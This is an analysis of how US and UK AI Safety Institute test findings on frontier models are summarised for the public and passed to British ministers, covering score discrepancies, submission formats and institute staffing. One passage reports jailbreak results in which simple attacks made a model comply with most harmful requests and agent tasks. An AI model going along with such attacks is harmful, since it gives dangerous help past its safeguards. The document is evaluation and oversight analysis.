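The two summaries seem inconsistent. In the November summary, the upgraded Sonnet scored 57% on US AISI's machine-learning tasks. In the December summary, the best reference model scored 49% on tasks the institutes described in the same words, even though the upgraded Sonnet was one of the reference models.

The explanation is in the technical reports. US AISI had tested Sonnet again under different rules, and it scored 48.6%. The best reference model, o1-preview, scored 48.7%. In November each attempt could last 60 messages, with up to ten minutes of computing after each message, or ten hours in theory. In December US AISI raised the limit to 100 messages but capped total computing time at two hours. It also changed the rules on when an agent could submit its work and stop.

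The set of tasks had apparently shrunk too. The December report refers to nine tasks, but its results list only eight, without one on predicting house prices, and the published averages match those eight. This doesn't explain the fall. Without the house-price task, Sonnet's November score would have been slightly higher, at 58%. Recalculating the November averages for the eight shared tasks shows that all three models in both rounds did worse in December:

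| Model | November score, eight shared tasks | December score | Average computing time per attempt in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Sonnet | 58% | 49% | 73 minutes |
| Earlier Sonnet | 44% | 30% | 89 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 24% | 59 minutes |

The earlier Sonnet had been on the market since June, so its 14-point fall is unlikely to reflect a change in the model. The new time limit is a plausible cause. The models that had used the most computing time in November lost the most in December, and an agent that ran out of time without submitting anything may have scored zero. Three models are too few to confirm this, and chance may account for some of the change. US AISI and UK AISI described the new rules in the December report but did not compare the results with November's.

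The December summary doesn't mention the new rules or the retest, and it doesn't name the best reference model. A minister's adviser who compared it with the November summary might have concluded that progress in automating AI research had stalled, when the institutes had changed the test.

The top score on AISI's apprentice-level tasks also changed. In November the upgraded Sonnet scored 36%, the highest of any model tested, and in December it scored 46%, the highest of the reference models. AISI had retested it on 13 tasks instead of 14, and it apparently solved six instead of five, which is enough to produce the ten-point rise. The technical reports do not explain why there was one fewer task. The extra success could be luck, or it could come from repairs to the agent, since AISI had already found in November that fixing two faults improved performance. The December summary again gives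 the new figure without explanation.

o1's own score on these tasks is uncertain for a more basic reason. In the opening list of cyber findings, US AISI and UK AISI gave o1 46%, level with Sonnet. In the detailed results they gave it 36%, ten points behind. The summary uses the lower figure and doesn't mention the other. Neither can be confirmed from the published data. Five successes in 13 would be 38% and four would be 31%, so 36% doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks. It does match o1's score for apprentice-level vulnerability discovery, which suggests a copying error, although some of AISI's other percentages don't correspond to whole numbers either and its scoring may have been more complicated than a simple count.

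The Sonnet technical report also contains two errors. Its text gives the best reference score in machine learning as 48%, but its results table gives 46.2%, which matches the scores for the individual tasks. The table also gives GPT-4o's total as 22.5%, although the scores above it average 34%. Neither error changes the overall picture, but the public summary repeats the incorrect 48%.

### The biology findings

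AISI published no biology findings for either model. The institutes said in both technical reports that AISI "is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time" and repeated this in both summaries, but gave no reason. Security is the most likely reason, given what TIME reported about AISI's general practice, but readers cannot tell whether the British tests found something worrying.

The public therefore had only US AISI's results, which came from a narrower kind of test. LAB-Bench asks about everyday laboratory work, such as interpreting DNA sequences and correcting experimental procedures. US AISI and UK AISI explained in the Sonnet technical report that these tests did not examine the model's knowledge of biological weapons or its ability to help with clearly dangerous work. The summary describes the questions as practical research tasks and leaves out that limit. A health minister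 would probably want to know about these untested areas. UK AISI may have had evidence on them, since it had argued in October that a government body is especially able to use national security information in its evaluations.

For Sonnet, the summary describes what US AISI did find reasonably well. The model performed well below human experts on three of the five sets of questions, about as well as they did on reading tables, and slightly better on DNA and protein sequences when it could use software tools. The institutes condensed this into two bullet points: the model performed below experts in most instances, and tools sometimes helped it outperform them.

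The o1 summary is less informative. In the technical report, US AISI and UK AISI found that o1 appeared weaker than human experts on four sets of questions and similar to them on the fifth. The summary compares o1 only with other AI models, even though the comparison with experts is more useful for judging danger. It also omits a stronger result for o1. When US AISI took the model's most common answer over 20 tries, it matched the experts on questions about molecular cloning, a technique for copying and recombining DNA. There were only 33 of those questions, so the match is approximate. The summary also leaves out US AISI's statement in the technical report that it was uncertain how o1's biological abilities might translate into real-world risks.

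### How others retold the findings

The trade news service MLex covered the Sonnet results on the day they came out. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) is only a paragraph long, but it includes the easily lost facts that the institutes ran separate tests and that only the American biology results were public. The headline puts "joint" in quotation marks, and the paragraph gives no scores or margins of error.

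The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, used the Sonnet findings to argue for more oversight of AI and for Congress to authorise US AISI formally. It chose the two areas with the most alarming results, biology and safeguards. Its article correctly reports that Sonnet with software tools could match and sometimes exceed human experts on DNA and protein sequences, but doesn't mention that the model was well below experts on most of the other biology questions. Both the technical report and the summary included that result.

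The group had better grounds for concern about safeguards, because the evidence that determined users could get past them was much stronger than the evidence that Sonnet was better than its rivals at hacking. UK AISI tested the upgraded model on a public set of harmful requests, using an unmodified attack designed for the earlier Sonnet. The model complied 78% of the time on the first attempt, and with 98% of the requests at least once in five attempts. Another simple attack raised the share of harmful agent tasks that the model went along with from 13% to 84%. US AISI also found that its attacks worked well, though it relied on an automated grader that gave the same score as staff on only 32 of 50 sample answers (47 were within one point on a five-point scale).

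The Center for AI Policy went further and compared Sonnet to a product that fails key safety tests, which it argued would be recalled in any other industry. The institutes had set no pass mark, and their disclaimer rules out treating the results as a verdict for or against release. The public summary may have encouraged the comparison. US AISI and UK AISI wrote there that the model had given answers "that should have been prevented", and the advocacy group used nearly the same words. The institutes were more careful in the technical report, where they explained that their tests could not determine which requests a model ought to refuse.

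The group conveyed one caveat better than the official summary did. It told readers that time and resources had been limited and that users would probably find more ways around the safeguards, so readers could tell that the tests probably understated how easily the safeguards could be bypassed. The prediction about users appears in the technical report but not in the summary, which suggests that the group had read the full report. The institutes' shortening is therefore unlikely to explain what the group left out about biology.

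A later Raconteur article, *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, told business readers that institutes in different countries use different methods, and that this had led some people to claim that such tests cannot be a basis for declaring a model safe or unsafe. The article presents this claim as outside criticism, although the institutes had made much the same point about their own results in the disclaimers of both technical reports.

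## How a test finding reaches a minister

US AISI and UK AISI wrote their 2024 summaries for the public, but a British minister would normally learn of a finding from a submission. AISI's November 2026 letter to the prime minister is public, but no submission about the test of a particular model has become public. Civil service guidance and former officials' accounts describe how submissions usually work, but how closely AISI's findings follow that route has to be partly inferred.

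### What is public

Ministers rarely confirm which models AISI has tested. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether AISI had seen the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on testing, for commercial and security reasons, though AISI aims to publish results where it can, according to Parallel Parliament. He gave a similar answer in February to a question about xAI's chatbot, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Grok* (2026). But in September a Cabinet Office spokesperson volunteered that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The quoted statement did not include the test results.

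Evidence to Parliament tends to be just as general. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), that AISI helps to "build cross-government understanding". In a House of Lords reply reproduced by Westminster Brief, the government called AISI's research "advice the Government listen to and take very seriously". Neither remark shows what form the advice took. Freedom of information requests have produced little more. One request to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2024) was about how AISI had chosen the guests for a conference in San Francisco.

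The closest published documents are two Australian submissions, from November 2025 and February 2026, about setting up the country's own AI safety institute. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources released them in *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026). Neither reports a model test, but they show what a completed submission looks like. Officials removed long passages before publication and marked many of the gaps with a reference to the part of Australian law that protects deliberations inside government. If Britain released a submission on an AI test with similar cuts, readers might see the facts but not the officials' judgement about them.

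### The parts of a submission

The most detailed British guide to the format comes from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs benefits and pensions. It published its template and instructions in response to *Freedom of Information request 248/2011* (2011). The right-hand column below shows how an official might use each part of the template for an AI test.

| Part | DWP's instructions | Possible use for an AI test |
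|---|---|---|
| Issue | No more than 100 words on the problem and the decision, including any cost | What the model did and why it matters now |
| Recommendation | What the minister should do, such as agree, choose an option or note | Agree to warn industry, or note the result |
| Timing | Routine (typically five working days) or urgent, with a deadline | The date of the model's release |
| Evidence | Evidence that backs the recommendation | The main result and perhaps a caveat |
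| Risks | The risks of each option, for example to reputation | The dangers of acting or waiting |
| Handling | The press office's advice on media interest | What to tell reporters and the developer |
| Annexes | Further detail for a minister who wants it | The technical report or a summary of it |

DWP wanted the issue, recommendation and timing to fit on one page. Evidence, risks and handling were to follow in a discussion of no more than two further pages, which should take a minister less than five minutes to read. DWP also warned officials that anything outside the main submission "probably will not be read".

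This template is 15 years old and comes from a department that doesn't test AI models, but its basic structure seems to be common. Martin Stanley's guide for civil servants, *Submissions*, recommends almost the same order and a limit of two or three pages. *Submissions of authority* (Greenway, 2017), a former civil servant's critique of the system, describes the typical submission as a three-page note with annexes. The Australian examples are longer, at five pages each before attachments. Stanley also notes that some ministers always want the supporting detail.

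### From the test to the decision

AISI does not appear to have published a description of its internal review, so the early stages are the hardest to reconstruct. Evaluators start with transcripts, scores and notes on faults in the set-up. They produce results with margins of error and test conditions, and leave out most individual runs. Colleagues then check the scoring and look for cheating. They may well add caveats, for example when a success depended on a bug in the test. They might also drop an ambiguous result if they are short of time.

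Somebody then has to write a judgement about what the results mean. In its April 2026 judgement on Claude Mythos Preview, AISI kept one important limit, that the targets were small and weakly defended, but left out the number of attempts and the token budget. It also did not tell ministers whether the model was safe. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that the institute would not aim to label any system "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions. It also promised "clear communication on the limitations of evaluations", but officials outside the institute may rewrite a finding after receiving it.

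Whoever drafts the submission adds a recommendation, a cost and a deadline to the judgement. The drafter also has to put the judgement in plain English, which can remove a caveat by accident. For example, most ministers won't know what "token budget" means. An official with 100 words for the whole issue can either use 20 of them to explain the term or leave it out, along with the warning that a larger budget would probably have produced a higher score.

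Other officials then approve or amend the draft, a step called clearance. DWP required the name of the most senior official who had cleared a submission, and wanted the author to show where finance, legal and other teams had agreed to it. Greenway describes a "sign-off gauntlet" that can also include the press office, scientists, statisticians and the permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant. Some of these people could catch a misleading number, as when a statistician restores a margin of error. But lawyers might remove details that a reader needs to interpret the score, such as which version AISI tested or which safeguards were off, because a developer regards them as commercially confidential.

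Press staff can shape a submission before it is finished. Stanley advises officials to draft the press notice first, arguing that hard-to-explain policies are often flawed. In the Australian case, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources gave the minister's office a draft media release and talking points on 20 and 21 November 2025, before a senior official cleared the submission on 24 November. Drafting press material first makes sense for an announcement but is riskier for a test result, because officials may be reluctant to add a caveat to the submission that contradicts a simple public message.

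The cleared submission goes to the minister's private office, the small team of civil servants who manage the minister's diary, meetings and papers. They also summarise the papers that go into the minister's "red box" of evening reading, according to the Institute for Government (2023), a think tank. A three-page submission may therefore reach the minister with a summary of a few lines on top, written by someone who has never seen the technical report. The Institute for Government's *Introduction to private office* encourages new staff to learn what drives their minister, so that they can filter and prioritise information.

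Special advisers, who are political appointees, often read submissions at this stage too. They can comment, ask for more work or, in some offices, hold a submission until they approve it. One former adviser told the Institute for Government, for its guide *Handling submissions as a special adviser*, that 30 to 50 submissions could arrive in a day. At DWP's five minutes each, reading them all would take between two and a half and just over four hours. Another described learning to "pattern match", predicting the minister's answer from a similar submission a few months earlier. This would work badly for AI tests, because two submissions about the same model could look alike even though AISI had tested a newer version with a larger budget for the second.

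The minister reads whatever has come through, often quickly. The Institute for Government warns ministers that officials can send them more paper than they have time to read. Stanley points out that if the advice sounds sensible, a minister may only glance at the reasons or ignore them. A caveat on the first page is therefore much more likely to be read than one on the third.

The last step is recording the decision. The Australian form offers the minister two responses, "Noted" and "Please discuss". Under the British government's *Guidance for the management of Private Office information and records* (2023), private offices should keep submissions with the minister's comments. But a minister who writes only "agreed" leaves no record of whether a caveat affected the decision. British departments must transfer records of historical value to the National Archives within 20 years, so historians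 may not see submissions from 2026 until the 2040s.

### Why recommendations encourage firm claims

A test can support a range of conclusions, but a submission usually asks for one decision. Stanley advises officials to phrase their advice so the minister can say yes or no, and not to recommend only a discussion. DWP told its officials to make sure the evidence backed the recommendation "or at least refers to it". An official who follows this advice has a reason to choose the version of a finding that best supports the proposed action, and a caveat can look like an argument against the official's recommendation.

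The DWP template also has no heading for uncertainty. Its risks section covers what might go wrong with each option, and its example is damage to reputation. There is no clear place to say that the test itself might have been misleading. An official could put this under "evidence", but that section shares two pages with finance, law, Parliament and the press.

Greenway argues more broadly that many ministerial decisions involve great uncertainty, and that good officials know a short paper cannot do it justice. The format still requires them to present a few options with risks attached, which Greenway calls guessing. Clearance adds to the problem because a submission is also a way of getting a whole department to agree, and wording that everyone accepts is often tidier than the evidence. This is one former official's testimony, but it fits the instructions that DWP and Stanley give.

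A firm recommendation doesn't actually need a firm finding. Suppose that a warning to industry costs £1 million and would prevent £50 million of damage if the threat is real. Issuing it is worthwhile, on average, if

chance that the threat is real > £1 million ÷ £50 million = 2%

An official could honestly write that the evidence is weak but the minister should act anyway, because acting would cause little disruption. For a more disruptive step, such as asking hospitals to disconnect some of their systems, the minister would need much better evidence. Stanley's layout allows this kind of honesty because it separates facts from argument. Submissions that only ask a minister to note something should also put less pressure on officials, who have no proposed action to defend.

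Greenway would rather let ministers explore the assumptions themselves. An energy department once built a calculator that let ministers choose from more than 20,000 versions of Britain's future energy system. Something much simpler might work for AI tests, such as a chart of how a model's score changes with the token budget.

### Urgent notes and oral briefings

Evaluators may finish a test only days before a model's release, which is too late for routine clearance, where Greenway has seen submissions circulate for months. Fewer people review an urgent note, which leaves fewer to weaken a caveat but also fewer to notice a missing one. The note is also likely to be shorter. When officials needed an answer by the next day, DWP asked them to explain why, and that explanation takes up some of the space.

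An oral briefing has even less room for detail, but the minister can ask questions. Asking "Could it do this to a hospital?" may bring out a limit on the finding that the written version left out, but only if someone present knows the answer. DWP advised bringing as few officials as possible to a meeting, including the lead official and the official who drafted the submission. Unless one of them worked closely with the testers, the minister may get a confident answer from someone who is also relying on a summary. DWP did require someone other than the drafter to check all data in a briefing pack, which would catch a wrong percentage but not necessarily a correct one given without the conditions under which it holds.

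Live demonstrations are another option. At the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) hearing in December 2023, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, offered MPs a private showing of the institute's tests. Watching a model break into a system would make the capability easy to grasp, but it could also leave a stronger impression than the evidence supports, since one success does not show how often the model fails.

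Some advice may never pass through a submission. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the prime minister's adviser on AI and AISI's chief technology officer, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Someone in both posts could explain a result and all its caveats to the prime minister directly, and there might be no public record of it. Stanley considers conversations useful for developing ideas but insists that officials should never rely on them for important decisions. Under the *Guidance for the management of Private Office information and records*, private offices should record who attended a substantive meeting and what the minister decided. They need not keep the initial notes once an official record exists, so questions and answers about a test's limits may be lost.

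### An invented example

The model, the results and the wording in this example are invented. AISI has tested "Model X", which its developer plans to release next Thursday. The minister has to decide whether to support a warning from the NCSC.

| Version | Invented text | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sentence | With its safeguards off and a budget of 50 million tokens per attempt, a pre-release version of Model X, working alone, took over a simulated company network with no active defenders in 4 of 10 attempts (95% interval: 12% to 74%), and its performance was still rising at the token limit. | The individual runs and the reasons for the set-up |
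| Submission paragraph | AISI has tested Model X before its release next Thursday. The model can take over a company's computer network without human help. We recommend that you agree to an urgent warning from the NCSC to all operators of essential services before the release. Acting late would carry a reputational risk. | The missing safeguards and defenders, the simulation, the six failures, the margin of error, the token budget and the version tested |
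| Oral brief | Minister, this model can take over a company's network by itself. | All of the above, plus the recommendation and the deadline |

The submission paragraph describes four successes on one simulated network as a general ability to take over companies. To correct it without making it longer, an official has to decide which caveats could change the minister's answer.

The lack of active defenders affects who needs the warning, because the test provides little evidence about well-defended organisations. The safeguards missing from the test affect when the warning is needed, because if they work, next Thursday's release will not immediately give every customer this capability. The margin of error matters less. Even at the bottom of the range, where each attempt has a 12% chance of success, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 72% chance of succeeding at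 least once. The token limit suggests the model could do even better, which strengthens the case for a warning but doesn't change who should receive it.

This version of the submission paragraph has 50 words, the same as the original:

> AISI has tested Model X, which is due for release next Thursday. With its safeguards off, the model took over a simulated company network that nobody was defending. We recommend that you agree to an NCSC warning to poorly defended operators of essential services, and that AISI test the safeguards before Thursday.

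The space came from the sentence about reputational risk and from trimming the original recommendation. The advice has changed too. The warning now has a narrower audience, and the minister learns that an important question is still open. The oral brief can keep both caveats in the original 11 words:

> Without its safeguards, this model can take over an undefended network.

The minister still doesn't know that the network was simulated or that most attempts failed. But the line can prompt useful questions about how good the safeguards are and how many British networks are badly defended.

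### The American route

CAISI's findings pass through more layers of government. Formally, a finding would go from CAISI to NIST's director, who is also an under secretary of commerce, and then to the commerce secretary, who could take it to the White House. The secretary's executive secretariat does some of the work of a British private office, including collecting comments from lawyers and from press and congressional staff. Officials at each layer have their own reasons to shorten a finding, and NIST's director and the commerce secretary are both political appointees.

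The department is organised this way, but any particular finding may have taken a different path. If CAISI's staff now report informally to a White House office, as two former officials told the Associated Press, their findings could reach the president's advisers without passing through NIST or the commerce secretary. The testers might then explain the caveats in person, but the findings would not go through the formal review that might correct a mistake or leave a written record.

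Congress gets its information separately. The House and Senate committees that oversee NIST can call officials to testify, and their staff can ask for private briefings. Agencies normally send written testimony to the White House budget office for approval, so the administration can change the wording before Congress sees it. Officials can discuss classified results only in closed sessions. At a public hearing, each member usually has about five minutes for both questions and answers, and a witness may get to explain a test's limits only if a member asks about them.

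## Who in the institute turns findings into advice

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has about 200 staff, more than 100 of them in technical posts, according to its *Director AISI* job advertisement. Many of the others don't run tests but help decide what ministers read about the results. AISI's job adverts are the best public evidence of who does this work. Several are undated, and they describe what the institute wanted from recruits, which may differ from what the recruits ended up doing.

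### Who writes and who approves

Researchers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) write the technical material. The *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert for its model transparency team includes drafting and critiquing the team's reports among the duties. Another advert is for a delivery post on Xander Davies's Red Team, which simulates attackers, and the recruit would work with both Davies and a deputy director for research. People at those two levels presumably check findings before they leave the team, though AISI does not appear to have published any rules about this.

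Ministers approve, as well as read, at least some of the AI Security Institute's test reports. The clearest evidence is the institute's *AI Model Evaluations* job advert, for an official who runs a testing exercise from start to finish, deals with the developer, and makes sure that reports "are agreed by Senior Civil Servants across Whitehall, and Ministers". The advert doesn't distinguish between reports for the developer, for the rest of government and for the public, so it's unclear whether a minister's office can ask for changes to what the institute publishes.

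The job paid from £44,195 and required no experience of AI. Whoever holds it presumably passes senior officials' comments back to the researchers, and has to notice when a small rewording changes the meaning of a result. Someone new to the subject might think that changing "took over a simulated network" to "took over a network" was ordinary editing.

Delivery staff also brief people directly. The AI Security Institute's *Delivery Advisor, Red Team* advert, which closed in August 2026, was for someone to take requests from across government, write the briefings and present them to non-technical audiences. One sample project was to lead a presentation at No 10, with researchers helping to shape the content. The adviser would not do research, but would get clearance from senior officials and communications staff before the team published anything. In other research teams, delivery staff also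 arrange ethical and legal approvals, according to another of the institute's adverts.

A strategy team of nine people handles most of the formal advice. According to the AI Security Institute's *Strategy Lead* advert, one official is responsible for all advice to ministers on AI security that cuts across several subjects. Its *Strategy Associate* advert is for a more junior official, who writes papers for the executive committee and submissions for ministers, with input from researchers and engineers. Knowledge of AI is desirable but not essential for either post. The lead must have experience of advising ministers, and the associate must have experience of strategy work.

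The strategy team also has to secure the political support that AISI needs to operate, so the people who describe AI risks to ministers have an interest in how seriously ministers take those risks. The team sees itself as a source of "friendly scrutiny" inside the institute, which may help, but no public evidence shows how often it tones down a claim.

Candidates for the strategy lead post had to write a ministerial briefing of no more than two pages. AISI encouraged them to use AI, then asked which model and prompts they had used. If staff work the same way, they may already be using language models to help shorten findings into briefings.

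Security vetting may also affect who gets to brief. AISI can hire technical staff of almost any nationality, but the highest level of vetting usually requires having lived in Britain for at least ten years, according to the AI Security Institute careers page. A researcher who recently moved to Britain might run a test but be unable to attend the most sensitive discussions of the results.

### The directors

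The AI Security Institute advertised for two equal co-leaders. The director would lead on policy, national security and operations, while the person hired through the *Chief Research Officer* advert would lead on science. Both would advise ministers directly, which on paper gives the scientists a route to ministers that doesn't depend on the policy staff.

UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported in August that Henry de Zoete had become director and Nate Burnikell chief strategy officer, and that Adam Beaumont, the interim director, was returning to GCHQ. It did not mention a chief research officer. De Zoete and Burnikell signed the November letter to the prime minister, and the institute calls them both "Directors". The signatures don't show how much the institute's scientists contributed to the letter.

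De Zoete was the prime minister's adviser on AI until July 2024 and led the institute's creation, according to the Oxford Martin School's profile, *Henry de Zoete*. Trendall (2026) reports in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* that de Zoete was earlier a special adviser in the education department and digital director of the Vote Leave campaign. Burnikell rose through the civil service but has also led AISI's research and evaluation teams, according to his government biography, *Nate Burnikell*.

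The founding director, Oliver Ilott, previously led the domestic affairs team in the prime minister's private office, according to another government biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that he now runs the AI Taskforce. AISI has therefore had leaders who understand how a prime minister receives information. They may be good at judging what will fit in a short briefing, but they still depend on researchers to tell them which omissions would mislead.

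### Jade Leung's two jobs

Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, a post she took on in August 2025. She has since left both posts, which the Cabinet Office attributed to personal circumstances. She is now AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and has a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. An undated AISI page still lists her in the old posts.

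The double role gave the prime minister an adviser who knew how the tests worked. It also meant that Leung was advising on evidence from an institute she helped to run, so a prime minister who wanted an independent view of AISI's work would have had to ask someone else. Her duties went well beyond testing. Narayan credited her with establishing AI Growth Zones, which are meant to attract investment, and with an AI deal between Britain and Ukraine. An adviser with such broad duties can weigh a risk against other goals, but may have less time to explain a test. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* noted in 2025 that AISI was no longer her only focus. No public evidence suggests that her double role distorted any particular advice.

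In October 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham was still looking for a new AI adviser. *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (EconoTimes, 2026), citing the Guardian, reported that the adviser would prepare for AI's effects on jobs and cover advanced AI and its use in public services. An adviser hired mainly for labour-market knowledge would rely much more on AISI's written summaries than Leung did.

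### What is known about CAISI

Much less is known about who writes advice at CAISI, which still lacked a permanent director in November 2026. If each employee cost $250,000 including overheads, its $10 million budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. This is a rough ceiling because it excludes staff on loan from other bodies.

In an organisation of that size, the people who run a test probably also write much of the first summary. This would help keep caveats in the early drafts, but they could still be removed as the summary moved up through the Commerce Department. A temporary director may find it harder to object to such changes.

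### Four ways to draft the advice

An institute can divide the work between researchers and policy officials in several ways.

| Who prepares the advice | What this protects | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher | The test conditions and margins of error | The paper is too long, or doesn't address the minister's decision |
| A policy official, from the report | Relevance, plain English and speed | The official drops a caveat without knowing that it mattered |
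| A researcher and an official together | Both accuracy and relevance | Drafting takes longer, and the two may settle on vague wording |
| An adviser with both backgrounds, in person | The minister's chance to ask questions | Too much depends on one person, and there may be no record |

The AI Security Institute (AISI) seems to use a mixture. Its strategy staff draft with input from researchers, which could mean anything from writing together to a quick check by email. AISI's *Technical Engagement Lead* advert describes something closer to a partnership, with a person who has a research record working alongside experienced civil servants, briefing senior decision-makers and building demonstrations for them. The most senior version of the post paid £145,000, more than twice the top of the strategy lead's range, so people who can both do research and advise decision-makers are expensive.

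Most of the evidence about how well each arrangement works comes from outside AI. Britain has had a government chief scientific adviser since the 1960s, and most departments now have their own. These advisers are usually senior scientists who work inside government. The Covid-19 pandemic tested the arrangement severely. Patrick Vallance, the chief adviser at the time, chaired the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) with Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, and they took the committee's conclusions to the prime minister.

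The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), found that before the pandemic ministers had not received a broad enough range of scientific opinion and policy options, and had not sufficiently challenged the advice they did get. It also found that advisers lacked the freedom to express differing views, and that groupthink often weakened their advice. These findings are a warning about policy officials who draft alone, because a minister can't ask about a disagreement that an official has removed. Joint drafting carries a similar risk, since two people who must agree on a text have a reason to leave their disagreement out.

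The Inquiry judged in its second main report, *Core decision-making and political governance* (2025), that SAGE had produced good advice very quickly, but that the government had limited the usefulness of that advice by failing to set clear objectives. A researcher drafting for a minister would likewise find it hard to choose the most relevant caveat without knowing whether the minister is deciding on a public warning, a budget or a new law.

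Advising in person had limits too. In notes written during the pandemic and later given to the Inquiry, Vallance described how Boris Johnson, then prime minister, struggled with graphs and statistics. Vallance also testified that the scientists had not been consulted on Eat Out to Help Out, a 2020 scheme that subsidised restaurant meals. An adviser with regular access to the prime minister can therefore still be left out of a decision where the evidence matters most.

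Spoken advice can also spread an idea that has little evidence behind it. In March 2020 one argument for delaying restrictions was that the public would soon tire of them, which became known as "behavioural fatigue". The Inquiry found that this had no grounding in behavioural science, and members of the government's behavioural advisory group have said that it didn't come from them. If officials had needed to cite a written source for the claim, somebody would probably have noticed sooner that it was unfounded.

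Several people who saw this first-hand now work on AI. Vallance chairs the AI Taskforce and reports directly to the prime minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Ilott led the strategy team of the Cabinet Office's Covid taskforce, where Burnikell also worked. They should know the old system's weaknesses, though they may also be inclined to rebuild the parts that suited them.

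The pandemic is an imperfect comparison because SAGE could draw on many university scientists who had access to similar data and could argue with one another in public. Few people outside AISI and the developer may have seen an unreleased model, so outsiders are less likely to spot an error in AISI's summary. Joint drafting is therefore more useful for AI tests than it might be elsewhere, at least when a decision depends on a caveat. For a routine note that requires no action from the minister, a policy official can probably work from the report alone.

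### How far should the advice go?

People who agree on who should draft the advice can still disagree about whether an institute should report only its findings or also tell ministers what to do. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described four roles for experts. A "pure scientist" publishes results and takes no interest in how anyone uses them. A "science arbiter" answers decision-makers' factual questions. An "issue advocate" argues for a particular option, and an "honest broker of policy alternatives" lays out a range of options so that decision-makers can choose by their own values.

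For the invented Model X from the previous section, an arbiter would tell the minister that the model took over an undefended test network in 4 of 10 attempts. An advocate would recommend a warning. An honest broker would describe the possible consequences of warning industry now, testing the safeguards first, or asking the developer to delay the release. Pielke was especially critical of "stealth" advocates, who present a policy preference as though the science required it.

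In public, AISI mostly presents itself as an arbiter. In AISI's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that the institute was not a regulator and would not determine government regulation. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government's December 2025 press release on AISI's first trends report, said the report was "not intended to make policy recommendations" and did not assess current real-world risks. In the same release, Leung described AISI's job as cutting through speculation "with rigorous science". She was speaking as both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser, and the adviser role presumably did involve making recommendations.

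AISI's recruitment adverts describe a more active role. The director has to be comfortable "making high-stakes recommendations" and provide "decision-ready" advice. The strategy lead has to "advocate for AISI's security position" when dealing with other government teams. These statements don't necessarily conflict with the public ones, since an institute can publish findings without recommendations and still make recommendations in private. But someone who had read only the trends report would not expect AISI to have a position to advocate.

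AISI has good reasons to report findings without recommending policy. Developers give it access to models voluntarily, and they may be less willing to hand over a new model to an institute that campaigns for restrictions. Testers also lack much of the information a decision requires, including intelligence about attackers and the cost of disruption to hospitals. An institute that has recommended a policy also has a reason to defend it when later tests suggest it was wrong.

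The pandemic adds another reason. Ministers often said they were "following the science", and Whitty told the Covid-19 Inquiry that the phrase had become a burden on the scientists. It made political choices look like technical ones and left advisers sharing the blame for decisions they had not made. If ministers could say "AISI told us to", they would have a similar excuse for their own decisions.

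On the other hand, a bare finding can be useless to a minister. Few ministers could work out whether "The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts" is alarming. If AISI declines to interpret the result, someone who knows less will do it instead, perhaps a press officer or a journalist. Choosing which score to put first is also a judgement, so an institute that claims to make no judgements may be hiding the ones it makes. Beaumont, as interim director, told Transformer that AISI should "resist false certainty" but also build evidence that lets government act "with proportion and confidence". To respond in proportion to a result, ministers need to be told how serious it is.

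Defenders of the findings-only view can reply that explaining a result is different from recommending a policy. AISI can tell a minister that an attack would probably work against a small, neglected network without adding that the government should pay for better defences. Those who want recommendations can answer that explaining and recommending are hard to separate in an emergency. If a model is due out on Thursday, only the testers may know whether a safeguard can be fixed and retested by Wednesday, and so whether waiting is an option.

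Both replies are right about different parts of the decision. If the decision is whether to ask hospitals to disconnect some of their systems, AISI can best estimate the chance that a model could break in, and it should give a figure even if it is rough. The health department knows far more about how disconnection would affect hospitals, and ministers should decide how much risk to accept.

This suggests that AISI should offer more than findings but usually not recommend a single option. It can say what it thinks the result means and which options are technically possible, and leave other departments to add the costs. This is close to the role Pielke called the honest broker, although he thought it suited a group with varied views better than a lone expert. One adviser would struggle to perform it in a ten-minute conversation with a prime minister.

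Advice about AISI itself needs more caution. When the institute recommends compulsory testing or a bigger budget for evaluations, it may well be right, but it would also benefit. A minister should get a second opinion on those proposals from someone outside the institute.

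## The AI Security Institute's letter to the prime minister in November 2026

On 29 November 2026, AISI's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent the prime minister, Andy Burnham, a four-page letter about the growing risks from AI. They warned that companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that AI's capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham read part of the letter to MPs the next day and asked the institute to publish it. Readers can therefore trace AISI's advice from its research to what the prime minister told MPs and then to news headlines, which is rarely possible.

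### How the letter became public

A cyberattack had forced services at DWP, the benefits and pensions department, offline the week before. On the Saturday, Burnham had spoken to the leaders of two of the companies whose models the institute tests: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. He asked both how concerned they were about the pace of progress, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office's news release about the letter.

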